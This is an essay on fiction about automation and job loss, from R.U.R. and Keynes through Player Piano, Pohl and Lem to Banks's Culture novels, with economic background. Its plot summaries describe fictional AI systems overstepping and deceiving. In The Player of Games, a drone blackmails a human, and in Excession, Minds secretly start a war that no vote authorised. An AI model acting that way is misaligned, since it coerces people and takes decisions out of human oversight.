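# Early fiction about AI and job loss, and its influence on what people expect of automation

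## Fear of machines taking jobs, from the Luddites to 1964

Fiction about automation and work covers novels, stories and plays in which machines or software do jobs that people once did for wages. Many of the best-known recent examples appeared between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s, including Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, Marshall Brain's *Manna* and Hao Jingfang's *Folding Beijing*, and they follow models from 1950s fiction. These stories take up a dispute dating back to the Industrial Revolution about whether people who lose their work to a machine will find other work, and who gets the money if they don't. Whether the stories changed what people expect of automation is a separate question and harder to settle.

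The dispute began in textiles, where early spinning and weaving machines took over tasks that artisans had done by hand. In 1811 the Luddites, English textile workers, rioted against the machines. Ten years later David Ricardo, a founder of economics, publicly retracted his earlier view of machinery. *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now* (Shiller, 2019) retells his argument that the income of landlords and capitalists could rise while the fund that paid labourers shrank. For example, a farmer might dismiss hired men, buy horses, and feed the horses what the men would have eaten. Alfred Marshall gave a more hopeful answer in his 1890 textbook. He argued that machines make manual skill unnecessary but also make factories larger and more complex, and that such factories need more people, especially managers.

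### Technological unemployment

The problem later became known as "technological unemployment", meaning job loss that occurs because machines or software take over work faster than people find new work. Shiller searched Google's database of scanned books and found that the phrase spread rapidly in the 1920s and 1930s. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) called the problem a "new disease" and attributed it to labour-saving discoveries "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". On that definition, the problem can end if people find new uses for labour quickly enough.

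Keynes called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment" in an essay he first tried out as a talk to small societies in 1928, before the Depression, and the slump did not change his long view. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have and can satisfy, from the desire to be better off than the neighbours, which may have no limit. If absolute needs are the ones that matter, he argued, the struggle for subsistence would end, and a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's wish to be doing something.

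Later writers call such a state post-scarcity, meaning that goods are so cheap to produce that nobody needs a wage to live well. Keynes anticipated something close to it with "dread". He thought the rich of his day, who had income and no duties, had mostly failed to use their time well, and he expected a general "nervous breakdown" when everyone else had as much leisure.

### How a machine removes jobs and how jobs come back

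Economists now split the question into parts. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. Demand for labour falls when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect) and rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Automation also raises demand for labour through the productivity effect. It makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and producers need more people for the tasks that machines haven't taken over.

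A made-up example shows how the three work. A town makes 1,000 shirts a week, and each shirt takes an hour of weaving and an hour of sewing. Workers earn $10 an hour and work 40 hours a week. The example ignores the cost of thread. Power looms then take over the weaving, at $2 a shirt.

| | Price of a shirt | Shirts sold a week | Paid hours per shirt | Workers | Wages as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
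| Before the looms | $20 | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 100% |
| Looms, sales unchanged | $12 | 1,000 | 1 | 25 | 83% |
| Looms, sales rise | $12 | 1,600 | 1 | 40 | 83% |
| Looms, sales rise, new task | $14.50 | 1,600 | 1.25 | 50 | 86% |

Displacement eliminates 25 jobs. Cheaper shirts bring back 15 of them, all in sewing. The other ten return only if somebody thinks of a new task that customers will pay for, which in this example is spending 15 minutes fitting each shirt to its buyer. Even then, wages make up a smaller share of the price than before, because $2 from every shirt now goes to the looms' owners.

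New tasks may not appear, and sales may not even rise. Suppose the looms cost $9 a shirt instead of $2. The price would drop only to $19, sales would barely rise, and about half the jobs would still disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies", and give automated customer service as an example. They consider these a greater threat to employment than brilliant machines, which at least make things much cheaper. As horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread in the United States between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of the value that farms produced fell from 33 to 17 per cent. But total demand for labour rose, because industry was growing, using more labour and creating new kinds of job.

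### Unemployment in *R.U.R.*

Ten years before Keynes published his forecast, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek made a very similar one in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The play, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923, opens in the head office of a company that manufactures artificial workers. The word "robot" comes from this play, though its Robots are made of synthetic flesh rather than metal.

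In Act One the managers explain the business to a visitor, Helena Glory, who wants to free the Robots. The engineer Fabry says one Robot replaces two and a half workmen. Busman, who looks after the commercial side, says a Robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. He adds that prices have already fallen to a third of their old level and that any factory that doesn't buy Robots will go under. When Helena asks whether the factories will then "get rid of all their workmen", Busman answers "Of course".

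Alquist, the company's builder, then remarks that "all the workers throughout the world will be unemployed". Domin, the general manager, agrees, but says that within ten years Robots will produce so much corn and cloth that things will be "practically without price". He expects poverty to end and people to be free of the degradation of labour, living only to perfect themselves. Alquist is unhappy with this because he thinks there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness".

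The play contradicts Shiller's claim that Čapek "gives no space" to the idea that Robots could cost anybody a job, though Shiller quotes an earlier passage from the same conversation. Two characters raise the point and two managers concede it. It returns in Act Two, ten years later, when Helena reminds Domin that workmen in America revolted and smashed the Robots, that people gave the Robots firearms to use against the rebels, and that governments then turned Robots into soldiers. Domin calls these "only passing troubles". The Luddite revolt thus helps to arm the Robots, who go on to kill almost everyone. Shiller could more accurately have written that Čapek gives unemployment little space. It takes up a few lines of a long play, nobody on stage loses a job to a Robot, and most of the horror comes from a world without feeling and then from the massacre.

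James Joyce, a contemporary of Čapek, also touched on the subject in *Ulysses* (1922). Leopold Bloom watches a pointsman, who switches tram tracks by hand, and wonders why nobody invents an automatic device. Bloom reflects that the pointsman would lose his job, but another fellow would get one making the invention. The journalist Daniel Akst points out in *Automation Anxiety* that the new job goes to a different person. Similarly, the weavers in the shirt town may not be the people hired to do the fittings.

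### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The argument came back in the early 1960s, when American unemployment stayed above 5 per cent while computers were moving into offices and factories. On March 22, 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three upheavals, in automation, nuclear weapons and human rights. W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald drafted it, according to *The Triple Revolution*, a notice in Dissent, two of whose editors had signed the memorandum. The letter to Johnson carried 26 names, including the chemist Linus Pauling; the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who added that he did not agree with all of it; Michael Harrington, the author of a well-known book on poverty; the student activists Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin; a union president; a retired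 brigadier general; and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. The printed pamphlet lists nine more people, among them the economist Robert Heilbroner and the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin.

"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, and predicted that it would bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. It said that a durable machine might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. The United States had added 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, but the memorandum credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of them. It predicted no significant job creation in the private sector once computers reached the service trades. It also said that people without wages would buy less, which would put others out of work.

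The committee wanted government to separate income from jobs by guaranteeing every individual and every family "an adequate income as a matter of right". The proposal resembles basic income, a regular cash payment to every person with no work requirement or means test. Shiller finds a version of basic income in Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* of 1797, and Theobald had argued for one in a 1963 book. The committee's plan had no work requirement, but it was not strictly a basic income because the committee never settled whether everyone would receive a payment or only those whose earnings fell short. For the transition, the memorandum also lists public programmes, including 100,000 extra teachers a year, public works and cheap housing. Theobald and Boggs dissented from that part because they expected machines to fill the new jobs too.

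Daniel Bell, a sociologist who sat on the automation commission that Johnson created that year, wrote the best-known reply, "The Bogey of Automation", for The New York Review of Books in August 1965. Bell denied that computers marked a break with earlier mechanisation, and wrote that manufacturing run by computers and a handful of workers "remains in the realm of science fiction". He argued that nobody could prove technical change was speeding up, and blamed unemployment on slow growth. Output per hour had risen by about 3 per cent a year since the war, against 2 per cent in the decades before, but the largest gains were in farming, and the rate in manufacturing was 2.5 per cent. Bell calculated that with 70 million workers and productivity growing at 3 per cent, the economy had to add about two million jobs a year to keep pace with productivity, plus about 1.5 million for new workers. It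 had seldom grown fast enough to do so. He also cited a survey of federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, in which computers had displaced 1,628 people in three years and put no more than 2 per cent of those out of work.

A reader, also writing in The New York Review of Books, objected that productivity figures are a weak measure of technical change. The objection is fair, and Bell himself had called the figures "gross". Still, he had the better evidence for the years in dispute. Unemployment fell below 5 per cent in 1965 without any guaranteed income. According to Akst, Johnson's commission concluded in 1966 that technology was not to blame for much of the unemployment, though it did put particular workers out of a job for a time, and that joblessness was concentrated among people with little schooling. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1947 to 1987 also support Bell, since displacement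 cut American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement added 0.47 per cent. The committee looks less mistaken for 1987 to 2017, when displacement rose to 0.7 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 per cent.

Bell's case also depends on people continuing to want more things, which Heilbroner doubted. When the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon forecast steadily rising family incomes, Heilbroner answered that demand must hit a ceiling unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that he had great respect for people's ability to think of ways to spend money without vomiting.

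### What would count as influence

By 1964 playwrights, novelists and economists had been describing the same future for more than forty years. Three kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others, might show that a story affected what people expected.

A documented citation is a record that somebody knew a story and used it, in a speech, memoir, policy paper or interview. Keynes's essay contains one. He quotes a scene from Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a professor lets a tailor's bill double every year and never pays it, and uses it to mock people who forever put off enjoying their money. Keynes therefore knew the book, but it may not have changed his mind, because a writer can look for a story to illustrate what he already thinks. Fiction can also draw on policy papers, as Philip José Farmer's 1967 story "Riders of the Purple Wage" did with the Triple Revolution memorandum.

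A measured change in attitudes is stronger evidence of a story's influence. Researchers ask people what they expect of automation before and after they read or watch a story, or compare them with similar people who did not. This can isolate the story's effect, though usually only for a single exposure and over a short time. It is too late to measure how *R.U.R.* changed attitudes when it appeared, because scientific opinion polling began only in the 1930s.

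Resemblance is the most common evidence of influence, and the weakest. Domin, in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, and Keynes both forecast a period of unemployment followed by abundance, and the regret for toil that Čapek gives Alquist is close to Keynes's dread of leisure. Yet Keynes does not mention Čapek in his essay, and both men could see the same factories and falling prices. Sometimes the dates alone rule influence out. The Triple Revolution memorandum could not have prompted Johnson's request for a commission on automation, although the commission looks like a response and the White House pointed to it when replying to the committee. Johnson (1964), in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, had asked Congress for the commission on March 9, about two weeks before the memorandum reached him.

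## Three models from the 1950s: Vonnegut, Pohl and Lem

Čapek gave unemployment only a few lines in *R.U.R.*, but in the 1950s three writers built whole stories on it or on the glut of goods that comes with it. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), people have enough to live on but nothing useful to do. In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954), robots make more than anybody can use. In a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, goods pile up while dismissed workers starve, because the law protects the owners' property. All three situations turn up again in later fiction. The origin of *Player Piano* is the best documented of the three. Vonnegut based the novel partly on a machine he had seen.

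### Life in Ilium

Vonnegut sets the novel in Ilium, a fictional factory town in upstate New York, after a third world war. Machines kept production going while the workers were away fighting, and the soldiers rioted when they came home to find their jobs gone. The government put down the riots and kept automating, as Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (2019) recounts. Engineers and managers now run the economy from one side of the river, and most other people live on the other side, in Homestead.

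Paul Proteus, the hero, manages the Ilium Works. As a young engineer he helped record the movements of Rudy Hertz, the plant's best machinist, on a tape that then ran the lathes without him. Rudy was proud that the engineers had picked him, but he lost his job as a result. Years later the two men meet in a Homestead bar, where Rudy, now old and still proud, puts a coin in the player piano in Paul's honour, and they watch the keys move with nobody playing.

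In Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, a young person's prospects depend on a test marked by a machine, according to *"Player Piano" (Revisited) in the Age of AI* (2023), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Those who do well can train as engineers. Most of the rest choose between the army, which no longer has any real function, and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, which patches potholes and flushes sewers with far more people than the work needs. Everyone, including the corps' own members, calls them the Reeks and Wrecks.

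Nobody in Ilium goes hungry, and Vonnegut gives the managers a good argument. At their annual retreat they watch a play in which a character called the Radical questions John Averageman, a former machinist. John earned $145 in his best week and now gets $30, so the Radical says that his income has dropped by about 80 per cent. This overstates the loss, because John usually earned a little over $100 with overtime, which makes the drop nearer 70 per cent. A Young Engineer then wins the argument for the managers' side. He asks whether John had a 28-inch television in those days, or insurance that paid his doctor and dentist, and John admits he had neither. The Engineer adds that Charlemagne could not have bought a single electric lamp.

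Both sides in the play argue about income and what it buys, and neither asks John what he does all day. Freethink's *In humanity's dance with technology, people lead. Always* treats this omission as central to the novel, arguing that the managers cannot make up for the loss of purpose because they haven't noticed it. Vonnegut sets poverty aside to look at uselessness alone. John's $30 is pay for belonging to the Corps, and much of the rest of what he receives comes as insurance, so it isn't a basic income in the usual sense, though some modern readers describe it as one. He has to turn up and pretend to work, which is a good part of the humiliation.

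The engineers are at risk too, and one of them, Bud Calhoun, loses his job because he invents a device that does it. Paul's secretary repeats his point that the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. When she asks about a third, he guesses that it has already been going on for some time, with machines that devalue thinking. Culture Monkey's *Vonnegut's Player Piano* (2008) quotes the passage, in which Paul credits the idea of the first two revolutions to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Vonnegut was openly borrowing a forecast from Wiener, who had published *Cybernetics* in 1948.

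Paul eventually becomes the figurehead of a rebel group, the Ghost Shirt Society. Its followers smash the machines, including many that the leaders wanted to keep, and the army surrounds the town. Paul and his friends then find a crowd cheering a man who has repaired a broken soft-drink machine. Paul guesses that the man is happy because he is busy doing what he most likes to do with his hands, which is replacing men like himself with machines. The leaders surrender.

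The ending is better read as showing that people can't do without work than that they can't do without their conveniences, because the first reading fits the rest of the book. While the riot lasts, the people of Homestead have something to mend. Vonnegut prepares for this earlier, when Paul sits on an automated train beside a retired conductor who complains that no machine ever delivered a baby. Paul is struck that the man doesn't think it unjust to give his job to a machine and only thinks the machine should do more.

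### The lathe at General Electric

Vonnegut worked as a publicity man for General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, from 1947 to 1950. His brother Bernard had recommended him, according to GE's *Kurt's Cradle*, and his job was to visit scientists, ask about their work and turn the answers into stories. Their work included "record-playback", a way of automating machine tools. The historian David Noble writes in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) that Vonnegut saw the record-playback lathe and described it in the novel.

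A machinist at a lathe shapes a spinning piece of metal by moving a cutting tool along it and in towards its centre. Record-playback stored those movements on magnetic tape. *Programming control system*, a patent from the same period, explains how:

1. Two long screws, each with its own motor, carry the tool, one along the workpiece and one across it. A sensor turns with each screw and produces an alternating voltage. As the screw turns, the peaks of this voltage shift in time against a steady reference signal, so the size of the shift shows how far the tool has moved.
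2. The operator sets the tool at a known starting point and cuts the first part. Meanwhile the recorder puts the reference signal and the two position signals on separate tracks of the tape.
3. To make a copy, the operator loads fresh metal, returns the tool to the starting point and plays the tape.
4. For each screw, a circuit compares the recorded signal, which shows where the tool should be, with the live signal, which shows where it is. Any difference drives the motor until the two agree. This goes on continuously, and the tool retraces its path.

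Two young GE engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, had a version running by 1947 that was accurate to a thousandth of an inch. Noble compares it with the player piano in *Forces of Production*, and the comparison explains Vonnegut's title. From the 1880s, a musician could play at a keyboard while a pen marked every keystroke on a moving roll of paper. Somebody punched out the marks, and the roll then worked the keys of another instrument. The Jacquard loom of 1804 ran on punched cards, but workers made these by drawing the pattern on graph paper and translating it into holes, thread by thread, rather than by recording a performance.

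Holmes's manager, Harry Palmer, called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", since cheaper workers could tend the machines once the tape existed. Vonnegut noted that a company would no longer have to spend time training a generation of machinists. In the real project, engineers rather than a machinist like Rudy Hertz cut the parts for the recordings. They worked in a laboratory and didn't tell the union. Early in 1946 a strike had closed every GE plant in the country, and machinists led the union that won it. In a 1977 letter to Noble, Vonnegut recalled that the company "wanted no publicity this time".

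In Portside's *Kurt Vonnegut Warned Us About the Dangers of Automation*, the anthropologist David Price writes that GE told Vonnegut not to publicise the machine. Nobody explained why, but Vonnegut later wrote that the union would have put the worst interpretation on it and frightened its members. Some managers and engineers told him privately that they were uneasy about replacing craftsmen, and he later said that their unease had inspired the novel. The novel clearly drew on GE, but the exact machine is uncertain, since Price describes a prototype that made rotor blades for gas turbines, whereas Noble says Vonnegut was looking at a lathe. The Kirk Center notes that Vonnegut also credited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* for the plot.

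By the time *Player Piano* came out, GE had given up on record-playback. Palmer said GE made no effort to sell it after 1949, when the company took a multi-million-dollar order for equipment using a rival method, numerical control. Under numerical control, a programmer writes out the tool's path as numbers from the blueprint, so no machinist has to cut a first part. The loom's card-makers worked from a drawing in much the same way.

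Noble thinks managers preferred numerical control mainly because it took decisions away from the shop floor, and his interviews partly support him. Earl Troup, a GE engineer, told him that with record-playback the machinist still controlled the machine's speed, the number of cuts and the output. Noble also records more ordinary reasons. The Air Force, which was paying for much of the development, wanted shapes that no machinist could cut by hand. Record-playback introduced errors during both recording and playback. GE showed it to machine-tool builders rather than to the small workshops that might have wanted it. The interviews show that managers wanted control, but they can't show that GE would have kept record-playback if the Air Force had wanted simpler parts.

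Noble's criticism of the novel itself is harder to answer. Each tape makes only one part. When the design changes, a skilled worker has to cut a new first piece, so a factory that ran on record-playback would still have needed a few people like Rudy. A British study of 1968 found six such machines in use, and the machinists who worked with them had kept their pay and their control of the job. Vonnegut took the kind of automation that depended most on skilled workers and had it replace them. This makes Rudy's story sadder and neater than the technology would have allowed, though the tapes did replace many machinists.

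### From satire to prophecy

Scribner published *Player Piano* in August 1952. Granville Hicks reviewed it in The New York Times, and Book Marks' *A 1952 Review of Kurt Vonnegut's First Novel* reprints his review at length. Hicks compared the book with Jack London's *The Iron Heel*, another novel about a failed revolt against a small ruling class, but noted that Vonnegut's rulers were engineers instead of capitalists. He found it less serious than *Brave New World* but very funny, and declined to say whether Vonnegut was "a trustworthy prophet". Kirkus Reviews was warmer about *Player Piano*, saying it deserved "more thoughtful attention".

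*Player Piano* sold poorly. David Standish (1973) wrote in his introduction to a *Playboy* interview with Vonnegut that reviewers had dismissed the novel once they noticed that it looked like science fiction. Students took up Vonnegut's later books in the 1960s, critics followed, and by 1973 colleges were teaching the early novels too. If *Player Piano* changed what many people expected of automation, it probably did so only after the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964.

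Since then some writers have cited the novel as evidence or used it to make an argument. Noble used it, together with Vonnegut's letter, in his history of machine tools. Price assigned it in a seminar on automation for first-year students, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and says it led to the most interesting discussions of the course. The Freethink essay responds to a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment as high as 20 per cent within one to five years. It retells the conductor's complaint to show how rarely Americans ask whether they want a technology at all, and argues that they are free to refuse one. Price had already decided to teach a course on automation, and the Freethink author was already writing a series about people and technology, so although the novel gave them a good example, there is no sign that it prompted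 their concern.

Other writers praise Vonnegut for making accurate predictions. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, published an article on the novel in the journal Science Robotics in February 2023. Her summary for Robotics Through Science Fiction, *The novel, Player Piano, started the familiar discordant tune on the rise*, credits him with predicting a machine that plays checkers, medical diagnosis by computer, recommender systems and "learning by demonstration", in which a robot copies what a person shows it. Rudy's tape is an example of the last of these, but GE had demonstrated the principle five years before the novel appeared, so Vonnegut was reporting it more than predicting it. Hicks told readers in 1952 that the machines in the book already existed.

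Murphy's case is stronger on the social forecast. In her reading, the novel's theme is that individual intelligence and creativity are "a comforting lie" people tell themselves about why machines can't replace them. She points out that Vonnegut's professionals collect ever more degrees to compete for fewer jobs, until an estate agent needs a doctorate. Here Vonnegut did extrapolate, even if Wiener supplied the starting point. Yet Murphy doesn't claim that the novel influenced her. In NPR's *The parallels between Vonnegut's science fiction and our modern-day world*, she says she went back to it only a few years earlier, after somebody mentioned that it had robots in it.

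Electric Literature's writer goes further and, answering Hicks, declares that Vonnegut was a trustworthy prophet after all, citing several forecasts, including one that automation would eliminate 40 per cent of the world's jobs within about 15 years. But a forecast from 2019 can't confirm one from 1952, and American unemployment was below 4 per cent in 2019. The AEI post claims that income inequality and artificial intelligence were "on no one's screen" in 1952, which is hard to reconcile with a novel whose hero cites Wiener by name. A review essay in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) argues more carefully that Vonnegut's imperfect, corporate kind of oppression resembles the present more closely than Huxley's or George Orwell's does.

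In 2008, the Culture Monkey blog acknowledged that machines had taken over some skilled judgement, such as deciding who should get a loan, but found nothing close to mass unemployment. It also noted that several European countries used about as much machinery as the United States but had very different gaps between rich and poor. If so, machines alone don't determine who ends up in Homestead.

### Too many goods: "The Midas Plague"

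Vonnegut's characters have enough goods but too little to do. Pohl, an American science fiction writer and editor, imagined a different problem in "The Midas Plague", published in the magazine Galaxy in 1954. Energy is cheap, robots do the manufacturing, and output far exceeds what anyone wants. The government issues ration books that set minimum quotas of food, clothes, furniture and entertainment for every household, and inspectors check that people have used their rations and not thrown them away.

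Pohl reverses the class system. The poor have the largest consumption quotas, so they live in mansions and eat until they feel ill. The rich have earned the right to live in a small house, eat a plain dinner and work more days a week. Morey Fry, a young engineer with a low rank, marries a judge's daughter who grew up with five rooms and can't bear his twenty-six. When they fall behind on their quota, Morey sets his household robots to wear out the clothes and use up the sports equipment. He expects to go to prison when the authorities find out, but they adopt the idea everywhere, and robots take over consuming the goods they make.

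The premise is absurd as economics, because somebody could reduce the factories' output. Pohl needs output to be fixed so that he can isolate excess from every other problem. Nobody in the story lacks an income or has trouble getting goods. Consumption has become a chore that people do for the sake of the factories, and work has become a privilege, as it has in Vonnegut.

Pohl later included the story in *Midas World* (1983), which still turns up in writing about AI and jobs. In her July 2026 essay *Work in the Future*, Tiff Graham discusses another story from the book, in which a congressman named O'Hare runs for re-election against a robot mayor. O'Hare is sure that voters want a human touch, and fails to notice that many of them are now robots. Graham says she doesn't expect a robot government. She recommends such stories as a way to think through futures that people may or may not want,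 which doesn't depend on Pohl having predicted anything.

### Full warehouses: Lem's twenty-fourth voyage

Lem wrote the adventures of the space traveller Ijon Tichy as mock memoirs over several decades. In the twenty-fourth voyage, first published in Polish in the mid-1950s, Tichy lands on a planet covered with shining discs in tidy patterns. An inhabitant explains how the discs got there. His people, called the Phools in the English translation, had an upper class that owned the factories and a lower class, the Drudgelings, who worked in them for wages. Inventors built new machines that needed hardly any workers, so the owners dismissed the Drudgelings.

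The factories now produced more than ever, but the Drudgelings had no wages and could buy none of it, so they starved while the goods piled up. The owners were in trouble too, because they had lost their customers, which is the demand problem in its simplest form. When Tichy asks why nobody shared the goods out, the Phool indignantly replies that the factories and everything in them belonged to their owners, and that taking any of it would have violated the freedom on which their society rested.

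The Phools built another machine and asked it to bring perfect order to the planet without infringing anybody's liberty. The machine turned them into discs and arranged the discs in patterns.

Lem's planet and Pohl's America have much the same factories and surplus, but Pohl's government forces people to take the goods, while the law on Lem's planet prevents them from doing so. Lem doesn't address what idle people would do with their time, because the Drudgelings die before the question can arise. He isolates the rule that a person must have either property or a wage to get anything, and shows it doing harm only after machines have abolished the wage. Writing in Communist Poland, he ran little risk by mocking private ownership, although a machine that imposes perfect order on everyone is an odd choice for a story meant to please officials running a planned economy. No English translation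 appeared until the early 1980s, so few American or British writers could have taken the pattern directly from Lem before then.

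## Iain M. Banks's Culture novels: abundance without jobs

On Lem's planet, the warehouses were full but the law protected their owners. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined abundance without such owners. His ten Culture books, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), describe a spacefaring society of about thirty trillion people who neither have nor need wages or money. Artificial intelligences called Minds, far cleverer than any human, run its ships and artificial worlds. In a 2010 email interview with Jude Roberts, Banks said he had been imagining the Culture since at least the 1970s.

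Banks wrote the Culture as a civilization of seven or eight humanoid species from elsewhere in the galaxy, though readers often take it for humanity's future. The early stories are set between about 1300 and 2100 AD, alongside Earth's history. Banks explained this and much of the Culture's economics in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay his friend Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup for him.

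### An economy without wages or money

Banks started with politics, arguing that settlements in space could break away from the governments and companies that ruled them. A settlement would have to be nearly self-sufficient, which would make it hard to control from a planet, and destroying it would mean losing whatever it produced. Inside each one, people would depend on their neighbours and their equipment to stay alive, and Banks thought that over generations this would change their ideas about property. He summed up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". He admitted that the breakaway was the weakest point in his history, because the old powers might have crushed the rebels. He assumed that some rebellions had failed, but that only one had to succeed.

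Intelligent machines appeared at about the same time and at first only helped people survive. People therefore shared before they had plenty, whereas on Lem's planet plenty came first. The philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) argues similarly in *Why the Culture Wins* that the series imagines a change in culture first and in technology second.

Banks also believed that a planned economy could be both more productive and more moral than a market, a view he called "profoundly unfashionable" less than three years after the Soviet Union collapsed. He argued that a market works like evolution, by trying everything and keeping what succeeds, with no distinction between unused material and a suffering person. Intelligence makes it possible to look ahead, choose goals and direct effort towards them. In his view, earlier planned economies had lacked the constant involvement of ordinary citizens in choosing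 the goals and designing the plans.

Banks doesn't answer the best-known objection to planning, Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the scattered knowledge that prices reflect. The essay credits the success of the Culture's planning to democratic participation rather than to the Minds' intelligence. A planner with that knowledge is less fanciful than it was in 1994. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei reports a suggestion from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

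By the time of the novels, the Culture has moved beyond a planned economy, to one so much a part of ordinary life that Banks thinks it hardly needs a separate name. The Culture has a saying that money is a sign of poverty. *POP culture*, a personal web page about the books, explains that money is useful only where goods are scarce. Even land, which robots on Earth could not multiply, is plentiful in the Culture, because most citizens live on Orbitals, huge spinning rings with land and sea on the inner surface. Banks calculated that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface area and room for perhaps 50 billion people.

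A few things are still scarce. In *Look to Windward* (2000), so many people want to hear a new symphony in person that they trade favours for seats and come close to reinventing money.

Čapek's Robots did the world's work until they rebelled. Banks avoids a rebellion by giving the drudgery to machines that can't resent it. He claims that a machine well below the level of consciousness can do any job, and that the Minds would regard a factory's computer as a "glorified calculator", no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree.

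### What people do all day

Human labour in the Culture is something like a hobby. Some production still benefits from intelligent supervision, and the Culture adjusts the amount of supervision to match how much of it people (and conscious machines) want to do. Banks explains in his essay that people hate to feel exploited, "but they also hate to feel useless". He comes close to admitting that some of the work exists for the workers' sake, as it does in Vonnegut's Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. In the Culture, though, work is voluntary and nobody depends on it for a living.

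*The Player of Games* (1988) tests whether that is enough. Its hero, Gurgeh, is one of the Culture's best board-game players, has beaten nearly everyone and is bored. He lets a drone help him cheat to try for a perfect win that nobody has ever managed, and the drone then blackmails him into a mission to the Empire of Azad, where a vast game decides people's rank and who becomes emperor. Playing for real stakes absorbs him as nothing at home did. The reader learns only at the end that the drone was working for Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which wanted him to bring the empire down.

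*Look to Windward* puts the problem more directly. Ziller, an alien composer living in exile on an Orbital, asks the Mind that runs it whether it could write a symphony as good as his, in his own style. It says it could, and he asks why he or anyone else should bother writing one. The Mind answers that some people spend days struggling up a mountain and find a party picnicking at the top who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted to make the climb.

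Ziller isn't easily won over by the Culture. He says its people removed almost every danger from their lives and then found those lives so hollow that they had to invent imitation dangers (quoted in Boucher and McAvan, 2026, *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*).

The Mind's answer works for anyone who enjoys the climb, but it does less for somebody like Rudy Hertz, the machinist in *Player Piano*, who wanted other people to need his skills. Banks recognised this problem and wrote that the Culture's humans would find mere enjoyment "a slightly empty existence", so they need the good works of Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, to feel "vicariously useful". But Contact employs only a small part of the population, and because the Culture has abolished need at home, Contact can do good works only while people elsewhere are worse off.

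### Passengers, pets and parasites

The most common objection to the Culture is that its people are dependents of its machines. In the first novel, an enemy of the Culture makes this objection when Horza, a shape-changer who fights for a religious empire, tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines". Banks himself wrote that in the running of starships, humans and drones of roughly human intelligence have "a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Boucher and McAvan leave out the reference to starships and quote this as a description of people in the Culture generally. But a Mind or another AI usually runs the Orbital people live on too, so the narrower meaning does little to weaken the objection.

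Banks gives several replies in his essay. Anyone may call a referendum on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. People may leave, but they lose the Culture's technology. When war with Horza's side approached, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and part of the losing minority declared itself neutral and never fully rejoined. The machines also have reasons to be friendly, because the AIs that design them make them curious and fond of existence. Banks thought such a machine would be bored by the idea of filling the universe with copies of itself.

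These freedoms are real, but they last only as long as the Minds respect them. Machines usually carry out and monitor the result of a vote, while humans take turns as something like liaison officers. On board ship, Banks says, even the most arrogant craft "at least pretend to listen". The plots give further reasons to doubt how secure these freedoms are. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly manoeuvres a cruel species into a war that no referendum authorised. Gurgeh's recruiters never tell him what they are using him for.

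The critic Alan Jacobs, in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), treats the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, with dark places that may contain the beginnings of its own critique. That seems right, since Banks plainly preferred the Culture to its enemies but kept writing about the people it bored or used. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026), objects to the premise. He thinks it very unlikely that machines like the Culture's would share human priorities, or that AI would produce limitless goods.

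### Elon Musk and "universal high income"

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the best-known admirer of the novels. He named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after Culture ships and his family office after *Excession*. In 2018 he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", as Carroll recalls in *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*.

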